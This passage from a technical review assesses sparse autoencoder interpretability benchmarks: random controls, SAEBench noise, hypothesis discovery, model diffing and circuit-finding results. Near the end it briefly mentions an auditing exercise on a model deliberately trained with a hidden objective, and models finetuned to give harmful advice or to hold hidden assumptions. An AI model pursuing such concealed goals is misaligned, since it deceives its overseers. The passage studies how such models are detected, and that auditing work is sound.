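stays within the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The nearly frozen decoder can therefore learn a good deal about the model's features. With a stricter limit of 0.95, the highest possible similarity to such a feature falls to about 0.31, and the causal score falls only from 0.728 to 0.681. Even a weak alignment seems to be enough for most of the score.

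The frozen decoder has a similar problem. Probing and explanation scores depend on when latents are active, which the encoder determines, and this control's encoder is fully trained. The frozen encoder is the better control for those two tests, and it did worse. Its probing score was 0.638 against 0.721, and only about 30 per cent of its latents had explanation scores above 0.7, while the trained SAE's average was 0.90.

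The causal test has a different weakness. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the controls scored close to the trained SAEs mainly because neither worked. The trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53, about what an edit that changes nothing would get, and the controls scored 0.48 to 0.52.

### A fully random SAE

Chanin's audit of SAE benchmarks is close to a reply, although he didn't design it as one. He took a published Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and made two damaged copies. In one, he shuffled the decoder so that each latent had another latent's direction. In the other, he replaced the weights with random numbers and adjusted the activation threshold to keep the L0 at about 125.

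| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Explanation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL Disentangle | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

The fully random SAE did much worse on all three. This is compatible with the results from the frozen SAEs, where training either half of an SAE seems to produce much of the score. The baseline for probing is still high. A random SAE gets 74 per cent accuracy, and someone who saw only that figure might think the SAE had learned something.

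Shuffling the decoder had no effect on probing or explanation. An SAE could therefore score well on both even if its decoder directions, which people use for steering, were useless.

### SAEs trained on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. As another control, they fed a trained model a new random vector for every token, so its activations had no consistent relationship to the text.

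They measured how well automatic descriptions fit the latents. A language model reads a latent's description and some passages with marked tokens, then judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. For Pythia-6.9B, the AUROC was about the same whether the underlying model was trained or random, while the control with fresh random vectors stayed near 0.5. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models, consistent with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that explanation scores differed between trained and random one-layer models.

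A random model can score well because it still gives each token a consistent direction. An SAE can then learn one latent for "small" and another for "tasks", and such latents are easy to describe. Some descriptions are still poor. One latent from a random model is active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its label is about "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

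Heap and colleagues found a difference when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on the first token in the vocabulary, p₂ the share on the second, and so on. A latent active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, as expected if latents there represent more abstract concepts. In random models it mostly stayed low. Some latents from the trained Pythia-6.9B had both a high entropy and a good explanation score, so the SAEs had found something in the trained model that the average explanation score doesn't reflect.

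### What a high-scoring control can discredit

When a random control scores as well as a trained SAE, the score is not evidence of learning, though the SAE may still have learned something. Similarly, if students who skipped a course get the same exam marks as those who took it, the exam may be bad, the course may have taught nothing, or both, and we can't tell which from the marks alone.

Researchers can fault the SAE itself only if they have a measure that would have been higher had the SAE found the right features. The artificial data provides such a measure, and three of the four designs did badly on it. For real language models, the evidence mainly points to faults in the metrics. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones.

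These controls also keep some real structure, which accounts for part of their scores. A random language model still represents different tokens differently, so any single-token latents an SAE finds in it may describe the model correctly. The frozen SAEs kept either a trained encoder or a trained decoder.

### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench, the suite by Karvonen and colleagues, brings together many of the tests that researchers use to compare SAEs.

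| Test | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| Reconstruction | How closely the SAE's output matches the activation vector, and how well the language model works with that output in its place |
| Sparse probing | Accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best few latents |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a written description predicts when a latent is active |
| RAVEL | Whether edits to latents change one fact and leave others alone |
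| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents makes a biased probe less biased |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing a few latents harms one probe but not similar ones |
| Absorption | How often more specific latents take over part of a concept |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of one subject only |

The suite now also includes a second probing test, based on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues.

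SCR starts with a probe that is biased on purpose. Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every nurse a woman. A probe for "doctor" can then succeed by detecting gender. The experimenters find the N latents most associated with gender, set them to zero and test the probe on data where gender and profession are unrelated:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

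If removal raises the accuracy from 0.65 to 0.71 and an unbiased probe gets 0.95, SCR is 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.2.

TPP uses one probe for each of several related classes, such as four professions. The experimenters remove the N latents that matter most to one probe:

TPP = (fall in that probe's accuracy) − (average fall in the other probes' accuracy)

If accuracy falls by 0.12 for the "nurse" probe and by an average of 0.02 for the others, TPP is 0.10. N is usually 10 for both tests, but SAEBench reports results for values from 2 to 500.

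### Repeated runs on the same SAE

Chanin first ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed, so any difference between the scores was noise. The seed affects, for example, which latents the explanation test samples.

He turned this noise into a minimum reliable difference, the smallest gap between two SAEs that someone who tests each of them once should take seriously. If s is the standard deviation over the five runs, then

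minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

The √2 accounts for noise in both scores. The factor 2.78 gives 95 per cent confidence and allows for s being estimated from only five runs.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAVEL Disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing, 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
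| Probing, five datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

If an old SAE design scores 0.800 on five-latent probing with the 113 datasets and a new one scores 0.805, the difference could easily be noise, because it is smaller than the 0.008 needed for a reliable comparison. A score of 0.812 would be a reliable improvement. On TPP with 50 latents, an SAE would have to score at least 0.177 to be reliably better than one that scores 0.094, which is nearly twice as much.

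More runs help. By Chanin's formula, testing each SAE five times and averaging would lower the TPP threshold from 0.083 to about 0.031. (The paper's rounded multiplier would give 0.021, but it doesn't follow from the formula.)

RAVEL's Disentangle score, the average of Cause and Iso, is stable partly because runs with a higher Cause score tend to have a lower Iso score. Cause and Iso have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but their average varies little. Telling SAEs apart on Cause alone requires a gap of 0.075.

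### Scores that fall during training

A score can have low noise and still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them at intervals. Two were BatchTopK SAEs and two were Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of latents so that each group can reconstruct the vector by itself. One of each kind had an L0 of 50 and the other had an L0 of 100.

Reconstruction, probing and explanation scores rose during training. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) scores rose with 10 or fewer latents but fell for all four SAEs with 50 or more. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) scores also fell for all four SAEs with 50 or more latents, and they fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even at the usual setting of 10.

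Taken at face value, the falling scores mean that training makes SAEs worse, which is possible. For instance, as latents become more specialised, a concept might spread over more of them, so removing a fixed number would remove less of the concept. But a score that falls for this reason still isn't a good measure of overall quality.

TPP at its usual setting is also poor at distinguishing a useless SAE from the original. The fully random SAE scored 0.002 and the original 0.046, but the original's score had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs. Chanin counts this as a clear difference, which seems too strong given that variation.

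### Telling similar SAEs apart

Researchers mostly need benchmarks to compare small changes to a design. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in a single setting, the number of nested groups sampled at each training step. He trained each variant three times from different random starts and tested the SAEs at several checkpoints. For each of 34 scores, he then calculated how much of the variation came from the variant:

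variant share = V(variants) / (V(variants) + V(training runs) + V(checkpoints))

Here V(variants) is the variance between the averages of the four variants, V(training runs) is the variance between runs of the same variant, and V(checkpoints) is the variance within a single run. The share was above 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand simulations with pure noise.

Only seven of the 34 scores passed this threshold. Three measure reconstruction in slightly different ways, and a fourth is the fraction of latents that are ever active. None of these four measures whether the latents stand for sensible concepts. The other three are probing on the 113 datasets with one latent (0.27), probing on the same datasets with five latents (0.25), and RAVEL's Disentangle score (0.25). Twelve more scores were between 0.10 and 0.20, which Chanin treats as weak evidence of a difference.

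RAVEL's place among the seven is doubtful. The variance between training runs of the same variant was as large as the variance between variants, and the rankings of the four variants were only weakly correlated across runs, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.67 for the two probing scores. The simulation treated every measurement as independent, but checkpoints from one run are affected by the same random variation, so a share above 0.20 can arise by chance more often than in the simulation.

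On nine of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP with 10 latents, a different variant won in each of the three sets of training runs. A researcher who trained each variant once would have reported whichever happened to do best in that run. The benchmarks were more useful for comparing SAEs that differed a lot. The average rank correlation between different scores was 0.44 across the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs in the longer training runs, but only 0.08 across the four similar variants.

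### Checking the scores against known quality

For the third part of the audit, Chanin used an artificial model with 16,384 known features. Many of these depend on each other, unlike the features Korznikov and colleagues used. In a real model, for example, "poodle" might be active only if "dog" is. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, and measured their true quality by pairing decoder directions with known features and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs. He then built artificial versions of probing, SCR and TPP. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so he couldn't check them this way.

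The table gives the rank correlation between each score and true quality. A good score should be close to 1.

| Score | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probing for one feature (1, 4 or 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 latents) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 latents) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

With 500 latents, better SAEs tended to score lower on SCR. Even with 10 latents, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE built directly from the true features. TPP scores at the usual setting were unrelated to SAE quality.

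Chanin recommends dropping both tests. The case is strong for TPP and for SCR with many latents, but weaker for SCR with 10 latents, where the correlation of 0.65 is about as high as for probing. He also notes that this correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 on altered versions of the artificial model, but each of those figures comes from only five trained SAEs, so much of the variation could be chance.

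Probing on the 113 datasets was the most reliable quality score overall. It had little noise and the best record at separating SAEs. Chanin attributes this to the larger number of datasets (the older version has five) and more careful training of the probes. However, the artificial test used simplified probing tasks instead of the 113 datasets. In this test, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with more than 99 per cent accuracy using 16 latents, although average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An SAE can therefore get a nearly perfect probing score even when its directions are far from the true ones.

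### Similar scores with different latents

Two SAEs with the same scores may not contain the same latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million, using four SAE designs and three language models.

Many SAEBench scores changed little with the amount of data. For one ReLU SAE on Gemma-2-2B, cutting the data from 500 million tokens to 5 million lowered the explanation score from 0.712 to 0.703 and raised the RAVEL score from 0.641 to 0.657. The single-latent probing score fell more, from 0.805 to 0.756. Ghosh and colleagues describe probing as largely preserved, but this drop of 0.049 is larger than the 0.035 gap that Chanin found necessary on another SAE for the same model.

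They paired each latent in the smaller-data SAE with one in the reference SAE, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counts as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities are above 0.7. The table gives the percentage of shared latents on Gemma-2-2B.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | 2.2 | 28.4 |
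| 25 million | 16.9 | 41.1 |
| 50 million | 28.9 | 47.3 |

Paired latents that don't meet this standard can have little in common. For example, one latent was labelled as responding to medical topics, and its partner to mathematical expressions and code.

The percentages would be easier to interpret next to the overlap between two SAEs that had both seen 500 million tokens. Chanin cites work by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts shared only about 30 per cent of their latents. By that standard, 29 per cent at 50 million tokens may not be low. But some of the latent pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list have the same position in both SAEs, which suggests that the SAEs had the same random start, and that would make matches easier to find.

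SAEs whose latents don't match may still have found something real. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gleb Gerasimov and others, which found that the unstable latents carry little information and, as a group, cover similar subspaces in each SAE. Two SAEs might therefore describe the same part of the activation space with different sets of directions. This matters little for reconstruction, but a lot for claims that a single latent is one of the model's own concepts.

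### Noise and the gap to other methods

The audit mostly concerns small differences between SAEs, but the gaps between SAEs and supervised methods are often far larger. On RAVEL with Gemma-2-2B, Chanin's SAE scored about 0.16 below the supervised skyline, about 40 times the minimum reliable difference. In AxBench's detection test, SAE latents with published labels scored about 0.25 below DiffMean. Chanin did not audit AxBench, so his thresholds don't apply to it directly, but this gap, averaged over 2,000 concepts, is nearly three times the largest threshold in his main results.

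Noise could matter more for the narrow comparisons, such as the one-point leads that SAE latents had over neurons at two of the best layers in MIB. But noise would not consistently favour one side. Neurons won 15 of MIB's 16 layer-average comparisons, which would be surprising if the two were equally good.

Repeating a test also does nothing about errors that recur on every run, such as the wrong labels in AxBench.

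## Tasks where the concept is not known in advance

RAVEL, MIB, AxBench and the probing studies name a concept first and then test how well each method finds it. The strongest defence of SAEs is that this setup favours methods that learn from labelled examples and doesn't test whether SAEs can reveal concepts that nobody has named. Some evidence supports this defence for analysing large collections of texts, but much less supports it for understanding a model's internals.

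### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

*Position* makes this defence by distinguishing tasks where the concept is an input, such as "Does this text mention dogs?", from tasks where it is an output, such as "What makes people click on a headline?" The output can be a familiar concept. Researchers know what surprise is, for example, but may not know that it attracts clicks. An SAE provides a long list of candidate concepts, and the researcher keeps those that predict clicks.

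Errors also do less harm in discovery than in detection. A latent that misses a third of surprising headlines is a bad detector, but it can still lead researchers to consider surprise. They can then have a language model mark every headline for surprise and check directly whether surprise is linked to clicks, without using the latent again.

The paper's example from inside a model comes from Jack Lindsey and others, who used a close relative of SAEs to study how a model writes rhymes. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", a unit for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". Further interventions supported the idea that the model plans its rhymes.

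*Position* acknowledges that some researchers think the most important problems involve known concepts. SAEs may also appear to do better at discovery because simple baselines have been tested less often on those tasks. Discovery tasks often lack the right answers that make it easy to run and score baselines on known-concept tasks.

### Hypotheses about clicks, reviews and speeches

The same five researchers had already compared discovery methods directly. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, describe a method called HypotheSAEs, which looks for concepts that predict an outcome:

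1. Convert each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and train a small SAE on the embeddings.
2. Predict the outcome from the latents, with an L1 penalty strong enough to leave only as many latents as the researcher wants hypotheses.
3. Have GPT-4o compare texts that activate each remaining latent strongly with texts that activate it weakly, and describe the difference. The description is the hypothesis.

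A latent may predict the outcome while its description does not. To limit this risk, Movva and colleagues define the separation of a latent or a concept as the difference between the average outcome when it is present and when it is absent. For outcomes between 0 and 1, they prove that

separation of the description ≥ separation of the latent − δ

δ = (1 − agreement) / (share of texts without the latent or without the concept, whichever is smaller)

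Agreement is how often the latent is active when the concept is present, or how often the concept is present when the latent is active, whichever is lower. Suppose a latent has a separation of 0.14, and it and the concept each occur in 5 per cent of texts. With an agreement of 0.95, δ is about 0.05, so the description's separation is at least 0.14 − 0.05 = 0.09. With an agreement of 0.80, δ is about 0.21, which is larger than 0.14, so the guarantee is no use. The description therefore still needs to be tested by having a language model mark the concept in new texts, which Movva and colleagues also did.

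HypotheSAEs was compared with three other methods. BERTopic clusters text embeddings into topics. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and uses a language model to describe its neurons. HypoGeniC prompts a language model with labelled examples to generate hypotheses. For Wikipedia articles and congressional bills, F1 measures how well each method recovered topics that people had already assigned. On the other three datasets, each method proposed 20 hypotheses about headline clicks, Yelp ratings or the party of a speaker in Congress. The table shows how many of these were statistically significant when all 20 were included in one regression on new texts. The numbers in brackets show how well the 20 together predicted the outcome, measured by share of variance explained for Yelp and by AUROC for the other two.

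| Method | Wikipedia, 5 topics (F1) | Bills, 5 topics (F1) | Headlines | Yelp | Congress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 | 0.67 | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.76) | 15 (0.70) |
| BERTopic | 0.48 | 0.65 | 1 (0.62) | 12 (0.65) | 10 (0.64) |
| NLParam | 0.15 | 0.32 | 5 (0.66) | 11 (0.58) | 8 (0.65) |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 | 0.25 | 3 (0.65) | 12 (0.78) | 5 (0.68) |

HypotheSAEs had 45 significant hypotheses out of 60, and no other method had more than 24. One hypothesis was that headlines about being surprised or shocked get more clicks, and another was that headlines with a question for the reader get fewer. According to *Position*, the SAE also beat a version that selected embedding coordinates directly, which is the equivalent of the raw-neuron baseline in MIB.

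HypotheSAEs has a smaller lead in predictive accuracy than in the number of significant hypotheses. Counting significant hypotheses within one regression penalises overlap, and HypotheSAEs picks its latents with a regression that tends to drop overlapping ones. It also used GPT-4o to write its descriptions, while HypoGeniC used the weaker GPT-4o-mini to propose hypotheses. Clustering was competitive at finding topics. On the bills, BERTopic nearly tied HypotheSAEs on F1 and matched the wording of the real topics better (0.88 against 0.78). BERTopic did worst on headlines, probably because "surprising" can describe a headline on any topic.

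HypotheSAEs has a clearer advantage in cost. Running it on 114,000 speeches cost $1.29, while HypoGeniC cost $11.02 and NLParam cost $69.92 on only 20,000. BERTopic was cheaper still, at $0.19.

### Stronger language-model rivals

A year later, a language-model method did much better. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Marini and colleagues, 2026) introduces ExperiGen, in which one agent proposes a hypothesis, another tests it on the data, and the first revises it based on the result. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4o's predictions that were correct on five of the paper's ten tasks. In the last row, GPT-4o had no hypotheses or examples.

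| Method | Deceptive reviews | Headline clicks | Persuasive arguments | Congress | Reddit debates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExperiGen | 78.0 | 70.0 | 94.0 | 79.4 | 77.5 |
| HypoGeniC | 76.0 | 63.2 | 93.0 | 72.6 | 61.0 |
| HypotheSAEs | 62.9 | 61.9 | 87.1 | 73.9 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o alone | 65.0 | 68.2 | 83.2 | 73.7 | 65.0 |

Six of the ten tasks had a second test set from a different source, which makes 16 comparisons. HypotheSAEs lost to ExperiGen in all 16, to HypoGeniC in 14 and to GPT-4o alone in 12. Its loss to HypoGeniC reverses the main result from Movva and colleagues, and small datasets may be part of the reason. Five of the ten tasks have fewer than 1,000 examples, which gives an SAE little to learn from. On Congress, which has 40,000 examples, HypotheSAEs beat HypoGeniC but still lost to ExperiGen.

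The result for GPT-4o alone is weaker evidence about discovery, because a model can guess which headline got more clicks without naming any concept that explains why. ExperiGen does produce hypotheses, and Sengupta and colleagues report that it found two to four times as many significant ones as earlier methods.

They also found that HypotheSAEs mistakenly linked the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" in the speeches with Republicans. The phrase is typical of whichever party has the majority, and 95 per cent of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. In sessions with a Democratic majority, the link reversed. Testing on new speeches from the same period can expose a bad latent or description, but not this kind of mistake, because those speeches would have the same imbalance. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*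 (2026) extends HypotheSAEs to account for such factors when it selects latents, but the researcher has to name them first.

### Finding differences between models

Discovery methods can also help find how a new model behaves differently from an old one. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) passed the responses of different models through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of its SAE latents were active. The method needs only the responses of the models being compared. It found, for example, that Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in questions more often than nine other models. A baseline in which a language model compared the responses used two to eight times as many tokens and found smaller differences on average.

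Jiang and colleagues also hid ten texts with odd combinations of traits, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the combinations, while a language model that read all the texts found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts. This is some of the best evidence for the defence of SAEs, because the researchers knew the right answers but told neither method what to look for.

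*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) then improved the language-model method for comparing models. A language model lists the differences between each pair of responses, a clustering step groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group. In three comparisons, this method predicted differences in new responses about as well as the SAE method, and language-model judges rated its findings about equally interesting. The paper did not measure cost, so the SAE method may still be cheaper.

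They also criticise the score that Jiang and colleagues used, which is equivalent to

score = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

Here frequency is how often a claimed difference applies, and accuracy is how often it then identifies the right model. A difference that applies to 10 per cent of responses and always identifies the right model scores 0.1. One that applies to every response but identifies the right model only 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, also scores 0.1.

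The language-model method and the SAE method found different kinds of things. When a new version of Gemini used more tables, the language-model method described tables that organise information, while the SAE method described the characters used to draw them. In a model finetuned on risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice, but only the language-model method detected that responses had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68.

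Both methods failed on a model trained to assume that its user was female. The assumption rarely showed in its responses to the 1,000 test prompts, so no method that relies only on those responses could have found it. Kempf and colleagues think someone with access to the model's internals might have found it.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Sometimes people would recognise an unwanted concept but have no labelled data that separates it from the one they want. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in such cases, and attributes only about 35 per cent to finding problems nobody anticipated. His example is SHIFT, a method he and others introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024).

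In their test, a classifier has to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman, so the classifier, built on Pythia-70M, mostly learned gender. The researchers identified 67 latents that affected its decisions, looked at the text that activated each one, and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession. They set those 55 to zero and, in one version, retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

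The Alignment Forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* tested a much simpler method, which deletes pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the biased data and trains an ordinary probe on the remaining text. The table gives accuracy in per cent on data where gender and profession are unrelated. The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

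| Method | All biographies | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Gendered words deleted, probe on layer 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 |
| Gendered words deleted, probe on layer 4 | 86.5 | Not reported |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 91.9 |

Deleting words matched SHIFT only at layer 1. At layer 4, which SHIFT's classifier used, deletion did worse than SHIFT with retraining. Someone with only the biased data would have no direct way to tell that layer 1 was better.

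SHIFT may have worked largely because it, too, removed gendered words. Setting to zero just the ten latents from the embedding layer, where the model has done nothing yet but look up each token, gave an accuracy of 85.6 per cent. The other 45 latents gave 84 per cent without those ten, but only 58.5 for the worst group. The post blames the dataset for being too easy and doesn't conclude that SHIFT is a bad method. (SAEBench's SCR test is based on SHIFT and uses a similar task.)

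Deleting gendered words requires knowing that gender is the problem, while someone who reads the latents might discover it. But Kantamneni and colleagues showed that ordinary probes can expose flaws in a dataset too, and Marks isn't sure that interpretability is useful for discovering the gender problem. He is more impressed that SHIFT can remove gender without labels for it. The deletion result made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder problems, though he still thinks it could help where deleting words wouldn't work. For instance, it can be hard to tell whether a model gives the answer it believes or the answer it thinks the user believes, because the two are usually the same. One reader doubted that such problems would be common if researchers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

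### Searching the training data

In 2025, Anthropic ran an exercise in which teams looked for a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into a model. Marks lists semantic search of the training data (finding texts by meaning instead of exact words) as a good baseline for the SAE-based approach, though this doesn't mean search did better. He takes the result mainly as a sign that it is easier than he had realised to understand training data without interpretability tools, which leaves fewer problems that need them.

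### Fair baselines and who can use them

A fair test of concept discovery would give every method the same texts, budget and language model, and would report results for every competing method that a user could run.

| Method | What the user needs | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE on the model's own activations | The model's weights and an SAE trained for it | High initial cost |
| SAE on embeddings or a reader model | Texts, such as the model's responses | Can't find what the texts don't show |
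| Clustering embeddings | Texts | Mostly finds topics |
| Asking a language model to read the texts | Texts | Expensive for large collections, and can miss rare patterns |
| Semantic search | The training data | The user must guess what to search for |

An outside auditor who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't search its training data or train an SAE on its activations. The natural baselines are then clustering and a language model, and an SAE trained on another model is worth the extra complexity only if it costs less or finds more of the rare patterns. A developer can use any of these methods, and should probably start by searching the training data if they already have a suspicion to check. Language-model baselines are likely to be stronger now than in these studies, which used models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The SAE methods would gain less from newer models,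 since they use them mainly to write and summarise descriptions.

Evidence supports using SAEs to find unknown concepts in large text collections. They are inexpensive, and they found planted patterns that a language model often missed. However, ExperiGen and the improved baseline from Kempf and colleagues seem to weaken the claim that SAEs are the best discovery tool.

There is much less evidence on discovering what a model represents internally, which was the original reason for building SAEs. HypotheSAEs works on embeddings, and Jiang and colleagues used a separate reader model, so neither study examines the internals of the model being studied. The rhyming example does examine them, but it is a single case with no competing method. Researchers have hardly tested the defence here, which is the main reason it has not yet been refuted. The model that assumes its user is female would be a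 good first test, since reading its responses has already failed to reveal this assumption.

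## Whether successive methods score higher on the same tests

Another way to judge progress is to see whether each new version of a method beats the last on the same test. By this measure, steering has improved most. The best scores on AxBench roughly doubled between January 2025 and May 2026, and some methods now beat prompting on that benchmark. Methods for finding circuits have improved less. SAEs hardly improved as detectors up to the end of 2024, though one design from 2026 is clearly better at causal editing.

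### SAE designs from 2023 to 2026

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, from the original ReLU version to the Matryoshka design. They used SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues had trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 16,000 latents. For each SAE, they built 16-latent probes for all 113 datasets and averaged the AUROC, then kept the result for the best L0 of each design.

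Over this period, new designs got better at reconstructing activation vectors at a given level of sparsity, but probing scores rose only slightly. The rise was considerably smaller than the spread of the data and was not statistically significant. Tests with scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled data showed similar signs of a small improvement. Six of the eight designs came out between April and July 2024, so the slope depends heavily on the oldest and newest designs, and the comparison could have missed a modest trend.

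Better reconstruction may be the wrong target. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) compares designs on artificial activations with known features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but did badly at probing and at recovering the features. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures despite poor reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues had seen the same pattern on language models.

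The clearest later gain comes from BeFOND, which *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* introduced in October 2026. An ordinary SAE encoder usually computes each latent separately, in one pass, so it can activate absent latents when directions overlap. Suppose latent A has direction (1, 0), latent B has direction (0.8, 0.6), and the activation vector is (1, 0). An encoder that measures how far the vector points along each direction gives A a value of 1 and B a value of 0.8, although only A is present.

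BeFOND has no trained encoder. It adjusts all the latents repeatedly, and each active latent suppresses others whose directions overlap with its own. Once latent A accounts for the whole vector, there is nothing left for an overlapping latent B to represent. A trained encoder can reduce interference between overlapping latents by learning different weights, but the paper proves that it can't eliminate the interference. When two directions partly overlap, no function of a single weighted sum always gives the exact probability that a latent is present.

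BeFOND also learns rare concepts faster. In ordinary training, a latent active on one input in 10,000 gets updates that average a hundredth the size of those for a latent active on one input in 100. BeFOND's learning rule largely cancels this difference.

With about 524,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, BeFOND scored 0.827 on RAVEL, against 0.748 for a BatchTopK SAE with the same amount of training data. It scored higher on both Cause (0.800 against 0.719) and Iso (0.854 against 0.776). The overall difference is about 20 times the smallest that Chanin considered reliable for this test on another SAE. It closes roughly two thirds of the gap between the BatchTopK SAE and the supervised skyline of 0.87 that Karvonen and colleagues reported for the same model.

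On the 113 probing datasets, the gain was much smaller. BeFOND's single-latent accuracy was 0.789, compared with 0.774 for a Matryoshka SAE. With five latents, the designs scored even closer together, and their ranking by AUROC and F1 changed with the number of latents in the dictionary.

The competing SAEs in these comparisons were trained on only 50 million tokens, which favours a design that learns quickly. But BeFOND also beat published SAEs that were trained on 8 billion tokens and scored 0.756 on RAVEL and 0.774 on probing. BeFOND needs more computation for each input. The paper compares it only with other sparse codes, so the results don't show whether it would beat an ordinary linear probe. The other 2026 design tested on these datasets, the shaped SAE, improved only slightly on its predecessors.

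### Circuits in the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task

MIB's private test sets let researchers compare later methods directly with the original baselines. In the 2025 shared task that Arad, Belinkov and colleagues describe, three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits.

A team led by Philipp Mondorf combined existing methods. Its parallel ensemble averages three estimates of each edge's importance, one from edge attribution patching (EAP) and two from its integrated-gradients versions (EAP-IG). Averaging can help when the estimates' errors partly cancel, but it can also hurt. In the earlier example with a true effect of 2, plain attribution patching estimated 0 and integrated gradients estimated 2.4, so their average of 1.2 is less accurate than 2.4 alone. The team's sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges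 to keep. A hybrid averages the scores from all four methods.

A team led by Yaniv Nikankin worked on how to build a circuit from edge scores. An edge's score can be positive on one sample of the training data and negative on another, so the team resampled the data many times and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. It also reserved a fixed share of each circuit for edges with the highest positive scores and filled the rest with edges that had large positive or negative scores. Finally, it chose the edges by solving an optimisation problem over the whole circuit instead of adding them one by one.

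The table compares the best baseline that Arad, Belinkov and colleagues list with the best submission, if there was one. Higher is better for CPR, which measures how much a circuit helps the model succeed, and lower is better for CMD, which measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the full model's.

| Task and model | CPR, baseline | CPR, submission | CMD, baseline | CMD, submission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
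| IOI, GPT-2 | 2.30 | 2.43 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 1.63 | 1.88 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 3.20 | 3.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 2.08 | 2.39 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
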